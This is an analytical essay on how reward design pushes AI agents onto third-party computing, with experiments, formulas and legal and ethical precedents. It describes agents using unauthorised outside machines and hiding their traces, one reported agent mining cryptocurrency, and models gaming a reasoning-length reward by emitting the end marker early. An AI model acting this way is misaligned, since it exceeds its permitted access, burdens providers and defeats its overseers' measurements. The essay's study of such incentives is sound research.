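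Whether more sophisticated agents reduce overload may depend on how scarce the resource is. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, repeated the game with groups of seven very small language models. Each model predicted the next round's demand, and a separate program turned the prediction into a decision. Varied agents that adjusted their behaviour caused more overload than simple random choosers when capacity covered less than about half the group, and less overload when it covered more. These models are far weaker than present-day agents, so the exact threshold may not apply to them.

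In the next game, from *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of a small GPT model each chose between two identical roads. A road with n drivers took 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers would see it and switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96 per cent of the agents avoided the named road and took the other. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but few did.

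The warning had less effect on other models, adding about 3 minutes for a Claude model and 5 for a Gemini model. With reasoning switched on, the same GPT model averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But a newer GPT model at its default reasoning setting averaged 92 minutes with the recommendation alone, so newer models and more reasoning do not reliably remove the problem. Every version of the instructions included a request to consider how others might react, which may have made such second-guessing more likely.

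People did much better in the same game, averaging about 62 minutes in groups of 20 with the warning. This seems to be partly because some habitually followed the recommendation while others habitually avoided it. Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents in groups of 20 and gave all of them the warning.

| Group | Average journey of the people | Average journey of the agents |
|---|---|---|
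| 15 people and 5 agents | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 people and 10 agents | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 5 people and 15 agents | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, so in this game the agents' crowding mostly harmed the agents themselves, or whoever would have sent them, and the people gained from it. The people could avoid the crowding because a second road had plenty of room. Outsiders at a service with a single queue could not avoid it this way. The comparison between people and agents is inexact because only the people played for a bonus that depended on their own journey times.

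Extra capacity may go unused if all the agents respond to it in the same way. In the main part of the two-server experiment, server A had failed and then recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. Ezaki and colleagues set up a final round with nine jobs left, of which the two servers could complete eight, and told the agents that a recent request to A had succeeded. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A, which completed six jobs while B stood idle. The fifth, a Gemini model, chose B, the smaller server, more often and completed fewer than five jobs on average. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 74 per cent chance of picking A, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

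The researchers then gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for. The average rose from 6 to about 7.4 jobs for one GPT model and from 4.9 to 7.4 for Gemini. Another GPT model and a Claude model barely changed their choices. Giving all nine agents the same number made the first GPT model do worse than before, since whole groups still moved together. The agents could not see one another's current choices, and their instructions were only to complete their own jobs. Crowding also did no harm when the load was lighter. With six jobs left instead of nine, all the agents could choose A and every job still got done.

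## How a missing charge shapes what an agent learns

In the bus task, charging the agent for the operator's machine time would encourage it to use a free cloud account instead. A simple formula shows when switching benefits the agent and when it wastes resources overall.

### The reward and the cost it leaves out

Suppose a task needs some computing, which the agent can do on the operator's machine or on an outside service. Let s be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let x be the number of units of computing the agent uses inside and y the number it uses outside. The reward is then

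R = s − px − ky

Here p is the charge for each metered unit on the operator's machine, and k is the amount the reward deducts for the tool calls and tokens the agent uses to get a unit from outside, which involves finding the service, registering, sending the data and fetching the result. The formula does not include e, the provider's cost per unit, which covers machines, bandwidth, staff and any delay to other users.

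Moving one unit of work outside changes the reward by p − k, so the agent gains whenever k is smaller than p, no matter how large e is. If p equals the operator's actual cost per unit, the move changes the total cost to everyone by k + e − p, so it saves resources overall only if e is smaller than p − k.

A higher charge for using the operator's machine makes more outside resources attractive to the agent. Suppose a public API takes 0.004 of trouble per unit, a free account takes 0.012, and a service guarded by picture puzzles takes 0.03. At a charge of 0.01 per unit, only the API is worth using. At 0.02, the free account is also worth using, and at 0.04, all three are.

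Opening an account takes the same few calls whether the agent then runs one computation or a thousand. If opening it costs the agent 0.05 and each unit afterwards is free, the account is worth opening for any job of three or more units that would otherwise be charged at 0.02 each. Providers can discourage such use by making access harder, as GitLab did when it began asking new free users for a payment card.

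He et al. describe an agent's choice between its own processing and outside tools in terms that economists use for firms. An agent switches to outside tools when its own processing becomes too expensive or inaccurate, much as a factory may buy parts that it could make only at high cost. The price a factory pays brings its supplier's costs into the decision, but a free service has no price to convey its provider's costs to the agent.

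### The same task done inside and outside

An example task needs 10 units of computing. The operator's machine costs 0.02 per unit, and training deducts that amount from the agent's reward. Using an outside service takes the agent effort equivalent to 0.005 per unit. The table compares the two options when the service costs its provider 0.03 per unit and when it costs 0.001.

| | Inside | Outside, at 0.03 per unit to the provider | Outside, at 0.001 per unit to the provider |
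|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction from the reward | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reward for a success | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cost to the provider | 0 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Total cost | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

When the agent goes outside to the expensive service, it earns 0.15 more than it would by staying inside, but the total cost to everyone rises by 0.15. Going outside to the cheap service lowers the total cost by 0.14, so an operator that forbade it would waste that amount on every task. Going outside and staying inside have the same total cost when the provider's cost is 0.015 per unit. But the agent earns 0.95 outside whatever the provider pays, so it can't learn from its reward to use the cheap service and avoid the expensive one.

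Services sometimes fail, which limits the agent's incentive to use the outside one. If the outside service caused more than 15 per cent of attempts to fail, the average reward for using it would drop below 0.80 and the agent would do better on the operator's machine.

### One learning step

In many training methods, the agent attempts the same task several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward across those attempts. Training makes the behaviour in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the behaviour in those with a negative advantage less likely.

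Suppose the agent makes eight successful attempts, two outside and six inside, with an average reward of 0.8375. Each outside attempt has an advantage of +0.1125, and each inside attempt has an advantage of −0.0375. The update therefore makes the agent less likely to repeat what it did in the six inside attempts, even though they succeeded.

*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) gives the general form. Its agent watches a video and can answer a question directly or use tools that reduce its reward, such as zooming in or recalling an earlier scene. If a share π of attempts takes the uncharged action, and that action earns d more on average than the charged ones, its expected advantage is (1 − π)d. If a quarter of attempts use the outside service and the difference is 0.15, the advantage is the same 0.1125. The result holds when the charge outweighs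 any accuracy the tools add. The uncharged action in that paper is answering without help, which burdens no provider, but the arithmetic is the same for an outside service.

By the same formula, once three quarters of attempts go outside, each outside attempt has an advantage of only +0.0375, while each inside attempt has an advantage of −0.1125. The pressure on the agent to stop using the operator's machine is then three times as strong as at the start.

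*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes, for search agents, how a widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) normalises rewards within the group. The usual form of GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread, though some later versions skip this step. The standard deviation in the example is about 0.065, so the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58. If going outside saved 0.0015 instead of 0.15, the advantages and the standard deviation would both be a hundred times smaller, so dividing them would again give +1.73 and −0.58. A trivial saving therefore changes the agent as much as a large one when the attempts differ in nothing else.

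Failures in the group weaken this effect. Suppose two attempts succeed outside, two succeed inside and four fail inside. The normalised advantages are then about +1.13 for the outside successes, +0.86 for the inside successes and −1.00 for the failures, so training encourages both ways of succeeding. Training therefore favours the outside service most strongly on tasks that the agent already solves reliably. The effect also requires at least one attempt in the group to use the outside route, because otherwise there is no outside result to compare with the inside ones.

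### Rewarding only the measured part of a job

Economists have long studied a similar problem among employees. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. When pay depends heavily on a measured duty, the worker puts less effort into the others. A teacher whose salary depends on pupils' test scores may neglect what the tests don't cover. The employer may therefore do better with weaker incentives, even a fixed wage, or with rules that limit what else the worker may do.

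The agent should use everyone's machines sparingly, but training measures only its use of the operator's. If the operator set the charge below 0.005 per unit, using outside services would no longer increase the agent's reward. But the task's 10 units would then reduce the reward by less than 0.05, so the agent would have little reason to save computing at all. A rule against outside services would let the operator keep the higher charge, but it would also exclude the cheap service.

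The comparison fails because the school itself suffers from the neglect. If its pupils learn only what is on the test, the school gets worse, so it has a reason to change how it pays the teacher. An operator has no such reason when its agent wastes a provider's money, because the provider bears the loss.

### What happened when developers charged for tool calls

Charging an agent for tool calls during training reduces its use of them. *CARE-PO* gives each training task a budget, an estimate of how many calls it needs, and reduces the reward for a successful attempt as it uses more of that budget. Repeated calls count twice. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 3.42 calls per question on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require tools, compared with 8.26 before training. Its success rate hardly changed, at 39.8 per cent compared with 40.2 before. When the untrained model was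 only given a budget in its instructions, it made slightly more calls, 8.50 per question, and its success rate fell to 35.4 per cent.

More than half of the reduction came from attempts that used to run to the limit of 20 calls and almost always failed anyway. But a language model judged 21 per cent of the removed calls to be necessary. On four sets of simpler questions, where there was less to cut, the trained model made about a quarter as many calls as before and answered fewer questions correctly on every set.

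Token use fell along with the number of calls, so the model did not make up for the missing calls by writing more. It also could not switch to an uncharged tool, because the charge applied equally to web searches, page retrieval, Python programs and local files. The experiment therefore shows that agents respond to a charge, but it cannot show whether they would move to a service without one.

A charge can also reduce use that is worth far more than the charge. In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks in 22 languages and let it call a much larger model to translate. Without a charge, the smaller model learned to request translations for almost everything except instruction-following tasks. On mathematics in widely used languages, tool use rose from 0.7 to 87.7 per cent with no gain in correct answers.

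Jayarao and colleagues then deducted 0.1 from the reward for every call. On general questions in languages for which the model had seen little text, tool use fell from 66.2 per cent to 1.4 per cent, and the score fell from 76.0 to 48.7. The model could call the translator at most twice per question, so by making fewer calls it avoided at most about 0.13 points per question in deductions but lost about 0.27 points in correct answers. Its reward would have been higher if it had kept using the translator, even with the deductions.

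Jayarao and colleagues trace this failure to lucky answers. A model that barely understands a question sometimes gets it right without translating, and that attempt then outscores a correct one that was charged for translation. Training therefore discourages translation, so more attempts go without it, which strengthens the effect. Raising or lowering the charge did not help. Applying it only when the model had shown it could manage alone, by getting most of its attempts without translation right, did help. Tool use on the same questions was then 47.5 per cent and the score was 74.5.

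A visible price may not affect an agent that hasn't been trained to respond to it. In *AllocBench* (2026), a Claude Haiku model decided whether to build tools for future use. It built fewer as the stated price rose when the choice was abstract, but when it had to write the code itself, it kept building at nearly the same rate, even at prices where building almost nothing would have been best. The test covered one model and 24 randomly generated cases.

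Some methods are meant to shift work from a tool to the operator's own model, the opposite of the shift that would burden a provider. *AdaTIR* (2026) trained a small model to do more of its mathematical reasoning without tools. On problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, its tool productivity (roughly, correct answers per tool call) was more than twice that of ToRL, an earlier method.

The closest measured case of a model moving work to where it isn't penalized occurs within a single response. Several developers have rewarded reasoning models more for a correct direct answer than for a correct answer reached through long reasoning. The scoring program counts a response as direct if it begins with the marker that ends the reasoning. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the first stage of one such method, AutoThink, on contest problems. The model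 had learned to print the marker first and then reason at length, so the responses that counted as direct averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for those that counted as reasoning.

Gan and colleagues limited this by setting a maximum length for direct answers, which varied by problem, and giving any longer answer the lowest possible reward. In effect, the reward now took account of the work that had moved into those answers. All of that work stayed on the operator's machines, so no provider lost anything. None of these experiments measures a shift onto third parties, and no published test of one has been found. The prediction rests on the reward formula and this related evidence.

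Such a test would need an agent that can choose between a charged resource and an uncharged one that does the same job. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to offering this choice. Each task gives the agent a fixed budget and a set of tools, each with a price per call that may be zero. The price is only the money charged for a call, so a registry or public API would be free, whatever the provider paid. Raising the price of one tool while a free one remained available would show how much work the agent shifts to the free one.

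### How training teams handle outside services

Training teams already put some effort into avoiding outside services, mostly for their own reasons. *SearchGym* (2026) estimates that one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight attempts per question and three searches per attempt, would take about 720,000 calls to a search engine. Those calls would cost about $6,600 at the price per search in *ZeroSearch*, or $720 at the dollar per thousand calls that Zhou and colleagues assume when estimating other developers' search bills. They warn that real spending is probably considerably higher, because their estimates leave out exploratory runs.

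*SearchGym* replaces the search engine with an artificial one that the operator runs. *REDSearcher* (2026) did the same for its early experiments, citing unstable connections to real search services and the burden of querying them. Its version accepts requests in the same format as a real service and contains all the evidence the questions need, plus enough distracting material to make searching realistic. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), the search agent WebSailor-V2 uses a simulator for quick experiments and a managed connection to the real web for its final training.

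Simulating a service need not produce a worse agent. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun and colleagues replaced Google with a 14-billion-parameter language model during training, and the resulting agent did better than one trained with the real search engine. Controlling the simulator also let them make its results gradually less useful during training, which they could not have done with a real search engine.

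A simulator spares the provider from handling requests during training, but it does not by itself put the provider's cost into the reward. The *ZeroSearch* agent learned under an instruction that allowed unlimited searches, and Sun and colleagues then tested it on the real Google. An agent trained this way on a simulated public API could carry a habit of heavy use over to a real one. But every request goes through the simulator, including the thousands that a single tool call may send, so an operator could easily count them and reduce the reward accordingly.

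*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent called ROME, describes another approach. The team also caught its agent mining cryptocurrency on the training machines. From about 60,000 candidate tasks for reinforcement learning, the team kept about 2,000 of moderate difficulty. It removed tasks that depended on unstable conditions, such as outside services that limit request rates or block addresses. The team said it did this to keep the reward reliable. If a service refuses a request, an attempt can fail even though the agent did nothing wrong.

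The filter spares providers the load from training only if they already limit use. A small public server with no limits could stay in the set because it never refuses requests. The filter also removes the cases in which refusals would lower the outside route's score, so the agent trains mainly on services that are easy to use heavily and gets less practice in slowing down when a provider asks it to.

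### Charging the agent and paying the provider

An operator that wants to account for the provider's cost can include a shadow price in the reward, which is a charge representing a cost that doesn't appear on any bill. It can also pay the provider. These measures have different effects, as shown in the example of the service that costs its provider 0.03 per unit.

| Arrangement | Reward inside | Reward outside | Where the agent learns to work | Who bears the provider's cost |
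|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0.80 | 0.95 | Outside | The provider bears 0.30 |
| Payment alone | 0.80 | 0.95 | Outside | The operator bears 0.30 |
| Shadow price alone | 0.80 | 0.65 | Inside | Nobody, because the agent doesn't use the service |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.65 | Inside | Nobody, because the agent doesn't use the service |

Payment alone compensates the provider but doesn't change what the agent learns, because the charge isn't part of the reward. The operator now spends 0.35 on a task that would cost 0.20 on its own machine. The operator will probably notice this on the invoice, but the agent will change only if the operator then adds the charge to the reward.

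A shadow price corrects the agent's incentive but pays nobody, since it is only a number in a training program. The lack of payment matters when the service is cheap enough that the agent still uses it. At 0.001 per unit, the correct shadow price lowers the outside reward only to 0.94, and the agent rightly continues to go outside. The provider still bears an uncompensated cost of 0.01 per task. Over a training run of 64,000 attempts, that comes to 640 points, enough to pay for 3,200 such tasks on the operator's machine. An operator that wants the agent to use the service efficiently and the provider to be compensated therefore needs both a shadow price and actual payment.

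Winser's proposal that large companies pay $10,000 a year would bring the registries money, but the fee would be the same however many packages an agent downloaded. Even if an operator subtracted all its bills from the reward, one more download would not lower it. A fee per request could both compensate the registries and give the agent a reason to download less, provided that the reward included the fee.

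### Why the right shadow price is hard to set

The correct price depends on the provider's cost, which the operator usually can't see and which can change within an hour. Charging an average instead can teach the agent the wrong behavior. Suppose the agent meets the services that cost 0.03 and 0.001 per unit equally often, and the operator charges the average of 0.0155 for both. The outside reward is then 0.795, just below the 0.80 for working inside, so the agent learns to avoid both services, even though it should use the cheap one. If the cheap service is common enough to bring the average down to 0.01, the outside reward rises to 0.85 and the agent learns to use both, including the expensive service it should avoid.

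Even an operator that knew the cost in money would have to convert it into reward. If a unit on its own machine costs 10 cents and the reward deducts 0.02 for it, one point of reward is worth $5. A package download that costs a registry and its donors 0.003 cents should then reduce the reward by 0.000006. Ordinary variation in the number of tokens would outweigh a charge that small. But if a group of attempts differed only in that download, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards would give the charge the same effect as a large one. In either case, the agent would not learn how much the download costs.

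Existing methods adjust charges to help operators get short attempts without losing correct answers. *CARE-PO* lowers the charge for each call on a task that needs many calls, and *Synthesize and Reward* grants a larger allowance there, because a flat limit would punish useful exploration on complex tasks. A shadow price for harm to others should not work like this, because a search costs the search company no less when the question is difficult. A hard task can still justify many searches if solving it is valuable enough, but each search should carry the full charge.

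The charge must also cover every route the agent might use. If an operator charges for cloud accounts but not public APIs, the APIs become more attractive to the agent, just as cloud accounts did when the operator charged only for its own machine. Charging per tool call leaves a similar gap, because one call can run a loop that sends 8,760 requests. The operator can close part of this gap by routing traffic through a proxy and charging for requests and bytes, but those counts don't measure how much computing a request caused at the other end. The provider could measure that, but it would have reason to overstate the result if it expected payment. The operator would prefer a low estimate, because every increase in the shadow price pushes work back onto machines it has to pay for.

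## Whether use without loss to the owner is harmless

A shadow price represents a cost to the provider, so the correct price for a use that costs the provider nothing is zero. Suppose the agent in the bus task finds a university computer that somebody has connected to the internet without a password and that stands idle at night. The agent uses it for nine hours overnight to fit its forecasting models, then deletes its files and disconnects, and nobody at the university notices.

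The argument that using spare capacity wrongs nobody has two premises: a use wrongs an owner only if it leaves the owner worse off, and using spare capacity leaves the owner no worse off. Jurists and rabbis worked out versions of this reasoning for fires, rivers and empty houses long before computers existed.

### Grotius and the neighbour's fire

In *The General Rights of Things* (1625), a chapter of his treatise on the law of war and peace, the Dutch jurist Grotius held that people have a right to use another's property when the use does the owner no harm. He cited Seneca, who thought it no favour to let somebody light a fire from your flame, and Cicero, who asked why anyone should refuse to share what helps the receiver without loss to the giver. Grotius reasoned similarly that a river belongs to the people whose land it crosses, who may build quays on it and keep its produce, but that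 anyone may drink from it.

Grotius also defended a right of necessity, which lets a starving person take someone else's food. He assumed that the people who first divided up the world's goods wanted to depart from natural fairness as little as possible, and so left this exception in place. Because the owner loses something, Grotius set conditions that he did not set on harmless use. The person in need must first try other means, such as asking the owner or a magistrate, may not take from an owner who is equally desperate, and must repay the owner when possible. An agent that uses nine hours of computing to pass a test has no comparable need, so its use would have to be justified by the right of harmless use.

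But his examples fit some free services better than others. A flame loses nothing when it lights another, and a package on a disk loses nothing when someone copies it, but an hour of machine time used by one person is unavailable to everyone else. Cicero and Seneca were also writing about what an owner ought to allow. Their remarks suggest that it would be mean of the university to refuse a request to use its idle computer, which is a weaker claim than saying that the agent doesn't need to ask.

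### The lodger in the empty courtyard

In the Babylonian Talmud, a collection of rabbinic law and debate from late antiquity, Rav Hisda asks whether someone who lives in another person's courtyard without the owner's knowledge must pay rent (*Bava Kamma 20*, in Hadran's edition with an English translation). The answer depends on whether the owner would otherwise have rented the place out and whether the lodger would otherwise have paid to live elsewhere. These two conditions give four cases, each with a counterpart in free computing.

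| Would the owner have let it? | Would the user otherwise have paid? | Example with free computing | Does the user owe rent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent uses free cloud accounts during hours that the company could have sold, and the operator would otherwise have rented a machine | Yes |
| No | No | The agent uses the idle university computer while the operator's own machine also stands idle | No |
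| No | Yes | The agent uses the idle university computer and saves the operator a cloud bill | Disputed, though most of the rulings reported say no |
| Yes | No | The agent uses free cloud accounts during hours that the company could have sold, while the operator's own machine stands idle | Later authorities disagree |

Rav Hisda asked about a lodger who saves rent by living in a courtyard that the owner would have left empty. Rami bar Hama thought the matter was settled by an existing rule that when an animal eats produce lying in a public place, the animal's owner need not pay for the damage but must pay for whatever the animal gained. Rava objected that the owner of the produce loses it, whereas the owner of an empty courtyard loses nothing.

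The rabbis sent the problem to Rabbi Ami, who asked in reply what loss the lodger had caused, according to the Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma Daf 20b*. Rabbi Hiyya bar Abba admitted he had no answer. Two colleagues gave opposite reports of Rabbi Yohanan's opinion. The Talmud traces one report to a misunderstanding by Rabbi Abbahu, who had presented Rabbi Yohanan with the argument for making the lodger pay and took his silence for agreement. In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 21*, the rulings reported in Rav's name require rent only if the place is normally rented out.

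These rulings concern what the lodger owes afterwards. Owing no rent does not give a lodger the right to move in, or to stay once the owner finds out.

It seems odd for a lodger to gain nothing while the owner loses, since few people would squat when they have a free home. For an agent, the equivalent could be common. A charge for using its operator's machine can push the agent to a cloud company's machines, even when the operator's machine is idle and would have cost almost nothing extra to use. The operator then gains almost nothing, and the cloud company loses a sale.

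Dafyomi.co.il's *One Who Causes a Loss and Does Not Benefit* describes how later authorities disagreed about this case. Maimonides and the *Shulchan Aruch*, a sixteenth-century law code, make the lodger pay because he caused a loss, while the medieval commentators known as Tosafot exempt him because he gained nothing. Authorities also disagreed about when a house counts as for rent. One medieval opinion exempted the lodger if nobody was trying to rent the house at the time. Rema, who wrote glosses on the code, presumed that any house in his day was for rent, even if its owner had never let it.

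The same disagreement arises over a cloud company's unsold hours. If only actual demand counts, the company loses no rent when an agent uses its machines on a night when half of them are idle. On the other view, the agent's operator owes the price of the hours simply because the company sells machine time. Actual demand gives a better estimate of the loss, but an outsider seldom knows which hours would have gone unsold. Cloud companies also sell idle capacity at a discount, so the claim that nobody would have paid for the hours is true less often than it seems.

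### When spare capacity has a use

An idle computer may be there as a backup. Suppose the university keeps one free in case another fails, which happens one night in 200. If the agent's job were running on that night, it would delay the recovery and cost the university $2,000. Each night of use therefore costs the university $10 on average. Yet there is a 61 per cent chance that 100 nights will pass without a failure, so even a long record without losses is weak evidence that the use is harmless.

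The expected loss would nearly disappear if the agent's job stopped as soon as the university needed the machine. But the staff don't know the job exists, and the agent can't tell when another machine has failed. Entering unnoticed therefore makes a loss more likely. The university could lend the same hours safely if it knew about the job and could end it.

Use also causes wear and other small losses. When Rabbi Yehuda ruled that a lodger must pay, the Talmud explained his ruling by the blackening of the walls, a small loss that comes with living in a house. A computer uses more electricity when it is working. If the extra draw is 300 watts, nine hours use 2.7 kilowatt-hours, which cost about 40 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The agent's operator, meanwhile, might save $27 in cloud fees. Some later authorities would have the operator pay only the 40 cents, not the whole saving.

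An owner who loses only a little can still have a firm claim to compensation. In one Talmudic case, nomads paid some orphans a little to live on a rubbish heap the orphans owned, until a man displaced the nomads and built a mansion there. Rav Nahman told him to compensate the orphans and confiscated the mansion when he ignored the order. Similarly, a free tier may bring a company only a few paying customers, but an agent that takes a place from one of them causes a real loss.

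Using spare capacity may also lead its owner to buy more. The Talmud discusses a man whose fields surround a neighbour's and who fences them on every side, which benefits the neighbour. The man needed a fence anyway, but he can argue that the neighbour's field in the middle made it longer. A provider faces a similar expense if agents use its idle machines every night and the provider counts that use as ordinary demand when deciding how many machines to buy.

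Some uses help the owner. Rav also held that the lodger owes nothing because an empty house falls into ruin and a lodger looks after it. A person who regularly uses an old public server may similarly help its owner by reporting faults. An agent that deletes its traces and leaves doesn't help the owner in this way, though it could report that the server has no password.

### If everyone did the same

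Many small uses can add up to a loss that no single one would cause. In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), United States federal judge Whyte considered this problem in a dispute over a program that collected auction listings. Bidder's Edge let people search many auction sites at once. eBay wanted it to query eBay only when a customer ran a search, but Bidder's Edge preferred to copy the listings into its own database. The companies twice failed to agree on a licence. Bidder's Edge stopped for a time at eBay's request, then resumed after learning that other sites were listing eBay's auctions. eBay blocked 169 IP addresses, and Bidder's Edge evaded the blocks by sending requests through other computers.

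The program sent about 100,000 requests a day. eBay estimated that these made up as much as 1.53 per cent of all requests it received, while Bidder's Edge estimated no more than 1.11 per cent. eBay claimed damages of between $45,323 and $61,804 for ten months, or roughly 0.15 to 0.2 cents per request. Whyte found this calculation flawed because it assigned Bidder's Edge a proportional share of eBay's running costs without showing that its requests had increased them.

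Whyte nevertheless ordered Bidder's Edge to stop its automated searches until the trial, mainly because he expected other companies to copy it if he let it continue, and their combined searches could slow or disable the site. About 65 programs, each making the larger share of requests that eBay alleged for Bidder's Edge, would together have sent as many requests as the whole site then received. The prediction was more believable because Bidder's Edge had itself resumed searching eBay partly because its competitors were doing so.

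An appeal to what others might do can rest on the principle that nobody should claim a freedom that not everyone could share, whether or not others would use it. Whyte instead made a causal prediction, which fails if nobody is likely to follow the example. His prediction also concerns the effect of his ruling more than that of the searches, because his refusal to intervene would have encouraged imitators.

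The causal version applies more directly to training. If an attempt succeeds by using the university's computer, reinforcement learning makes later attempts more likely to use it too. In a run of 64,000 attempts, thousands could follow the first, even if no other operator hears of the machine. Judging each attempt alone would be misleading, because a single decision by the operator produces them all.

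### When the law requires an injury

The California Supreme Court's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) set a clearer limit on such claims. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 employee addresses over 21 months. He continued after Intel told him in writing to stop, and switched computers to avoid its blocks. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels, which is wrongful interference with someone's movable property. It offered no evidence that the messages had damaged its computers, slowed them or raised their running costs.

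The court ruled for Hamidi, by four votes to three according to Internet Library. It held that using another's computer is a trespass to chattels only if the use causes or threatens an injury to the computer or to the owner's rights in it. Briefly using some processing or storage was not enough without a measurable loss. The majority read the eBay decision as resting on the predicted effect of imitators, and saw no sign that others would copy Hamidi. It rejected Whyte's broader remark that taking even a small part of eBay's capacity was itself an injury.

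Intel also pointed to the time its staff had spent trying to block the messages. The court called it circular to prove an injury by the effort spent preventing it, since any owner could then create an injury by reacting. That is sensible as a rule of proof, but it leaves out a real loss to providers. An engineer at the university who notices unexplained activity at night can't know that the visitor is harmless without investigating. If that takes two hours, the university has lost two hours of work.

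The rule also leaves some interests unprotected, so a use can do harm without breaking it. In a later California case, described by the law firm Severson, people complained that others had copied computer files containing their private legal and medical information. Their claim of trespass to chattels failed because the files still worked as before, though the copying could still have injured them. An agent that reads a stranger's unprotected database may cause the same kind of harm while using almost no capacity.

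Richard Epstein, a law professor, urged the court to protect servers as strictly as land, whose owner can sue over a harmless intrusion. He expected most owners to keep granting access because they benefit from it, and the rest to negotiate licences, though the failed talks between eBay and Bidder's Edge suggest that negotiation is not always so simple. The majority answered that computers, like telephones, are personal property. The owner of such property may use reasonable force to protect it, but cannot recover damages when an intruder does no harm. The majority accepted, however, that a person may have no right to use another's property even where the law provides no remedy.

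### A nap and a snow-covered field

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that an owner can be wronged without suffering a loss. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), he imagines letting himself into a stranger's home and napping in the bed while the owner is out. He damages nothing and brings his own bedding, so the owner is no worse off. Most people would still say he had wronged the owner. Ripstein argues that the wrong is using something that was the owner's to control.

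This example is persuasive partly because it involves a bed. People care who enters their home and sees their belongings, and those concerns don't apply to a university's idle processor. The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided a case without that intimacy, *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes*, in 1997. A company wanted to deliver a mobile home across an elderly couple's snow-covered field because it was the easiest route. The couple repeatedly refused, but the company crossed the field anyway, without damaging it. A jury awarded the couple one dollar for the trespass and $100,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the award.

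The company knew that the owners had refused, so the case is less relevant to an agent that finds an open machine and has heard no objection. Hamidi had also ignored a refusal, yet Intel lost. American law therefore protects a landowner's decision to keep others out even when their entry does no harm, but gives a computer's owner much less protection against harmless use. A dissenting judge in *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (Cetient) thought this unfair to Intel, which had an interest in the integrity of its system.

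### The reply from those who count only harm

The view that only harm matters comes most famously from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets society exercise power over individuals only to prevent harm to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* (2006) names Joel Feinberg and Joseph Raz among its more recent defenders. However, *Harm Principles* explains that Feinberg held that preventing harm to others is always an appropriate reason for legal coercion, which leaves room for other reasons. His principle also concerns what the state may forbid, and people can wrong one another in ways the state should not forbid.

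Someone who believes that only setbacks to a person's interests can be wrongs might reply that the nap is a setback, because people have an interest in deciding who enters their homes, and the intruder damages that interest even if he leaves the sheets clean. This reply explains why the nap is wrong, but it undermines the harmless-use argument. If losing control over one's property counts as a loss, the agent caused the university a loss by using its computer without asking. The argument therefore depends on counting only things like money, wear and delay as losses, and by that definition the nap is wrong even though it causes no loss.

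Another reply is that the nap was reckless. The intruder could not be sure that the owner would stay out or never learn of the visit, so he risked the owner's peace of mind. This reply explains what is wrong with most real intrusions, including the agent's, since the university may have been keeping its machine in reserve. But it does not apply to the rare intruder who takes no risk at all, and a consistent defender of the reply would have to say that he does nothing wrong.

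An owner's control can also be justified by its results over many cases. Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, argues that a system of private property can give owners wide authority because people make better use of things under it than under the alternatives. Some owners will use that authority badly, for instance by leaving good houses empty, but the system can still be worth having. On this account, the university may keep people off a machine it is wasting, even though everyone would be better off if an agent used it that night.

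Gardner adds that such a system needs limits, and that some decisions may be too important to leave to owners. Grotius's right of necessity would plausibly be one such exception, but better bus forecasts would fall far short of justifying one.

### When using a computer was not theft

In the 1970s and 1980s, courts considered whether unauthorised computer use was a crime if it did no harm. *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977) concerned a graduate student whom a Virginia trial court had convicted of grand larceny for using his university's computer without authorisation. The Virginia Supreme Court overturned the conviction on grounds that did not depend on whether the university had lost anything. Larceny required taking and carrying away goods, and the court held that computer time could not be carried off.

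*State v. McGraw* (1985) came closer to the harmless-use argument. An employee of the city of Indianapolis had kept records of his private sales business on a computer that the city leased at a fixed rate. The Indiana Supreme Court held that this was not theft, because he had not meant to deprive the city of any part of the computer's value or use. His use did not raise the city's bill or interfere with its work, so he benefited without loss to the city, as in the case of the courtyard that the owner would have left empty.

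Both states then changed their laws. In 1978 Virginia's legislature defined computer time and services as property that a person could steal, and it later created a separate offence of obtaining computer services without authority. In 1986 Indiana made it a crime to knowingly access a computer system without the owner's consent. This offence didn't require anyone to lose anything, so the defence that had worked for the city employee would no longer help.

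### What the absence of loss can establish

If the university really loses nothing, it has no claim to compensation for a loss and no reason based on cost to refuse a similar request in future. A refusal might also waste a useful machine, and any wrong is less serious if there is no loss. But the absence of loss doesn't show that the university agreed or that the agent may return the next night, and it doesn't settle whether the operator should share its $27 saving.

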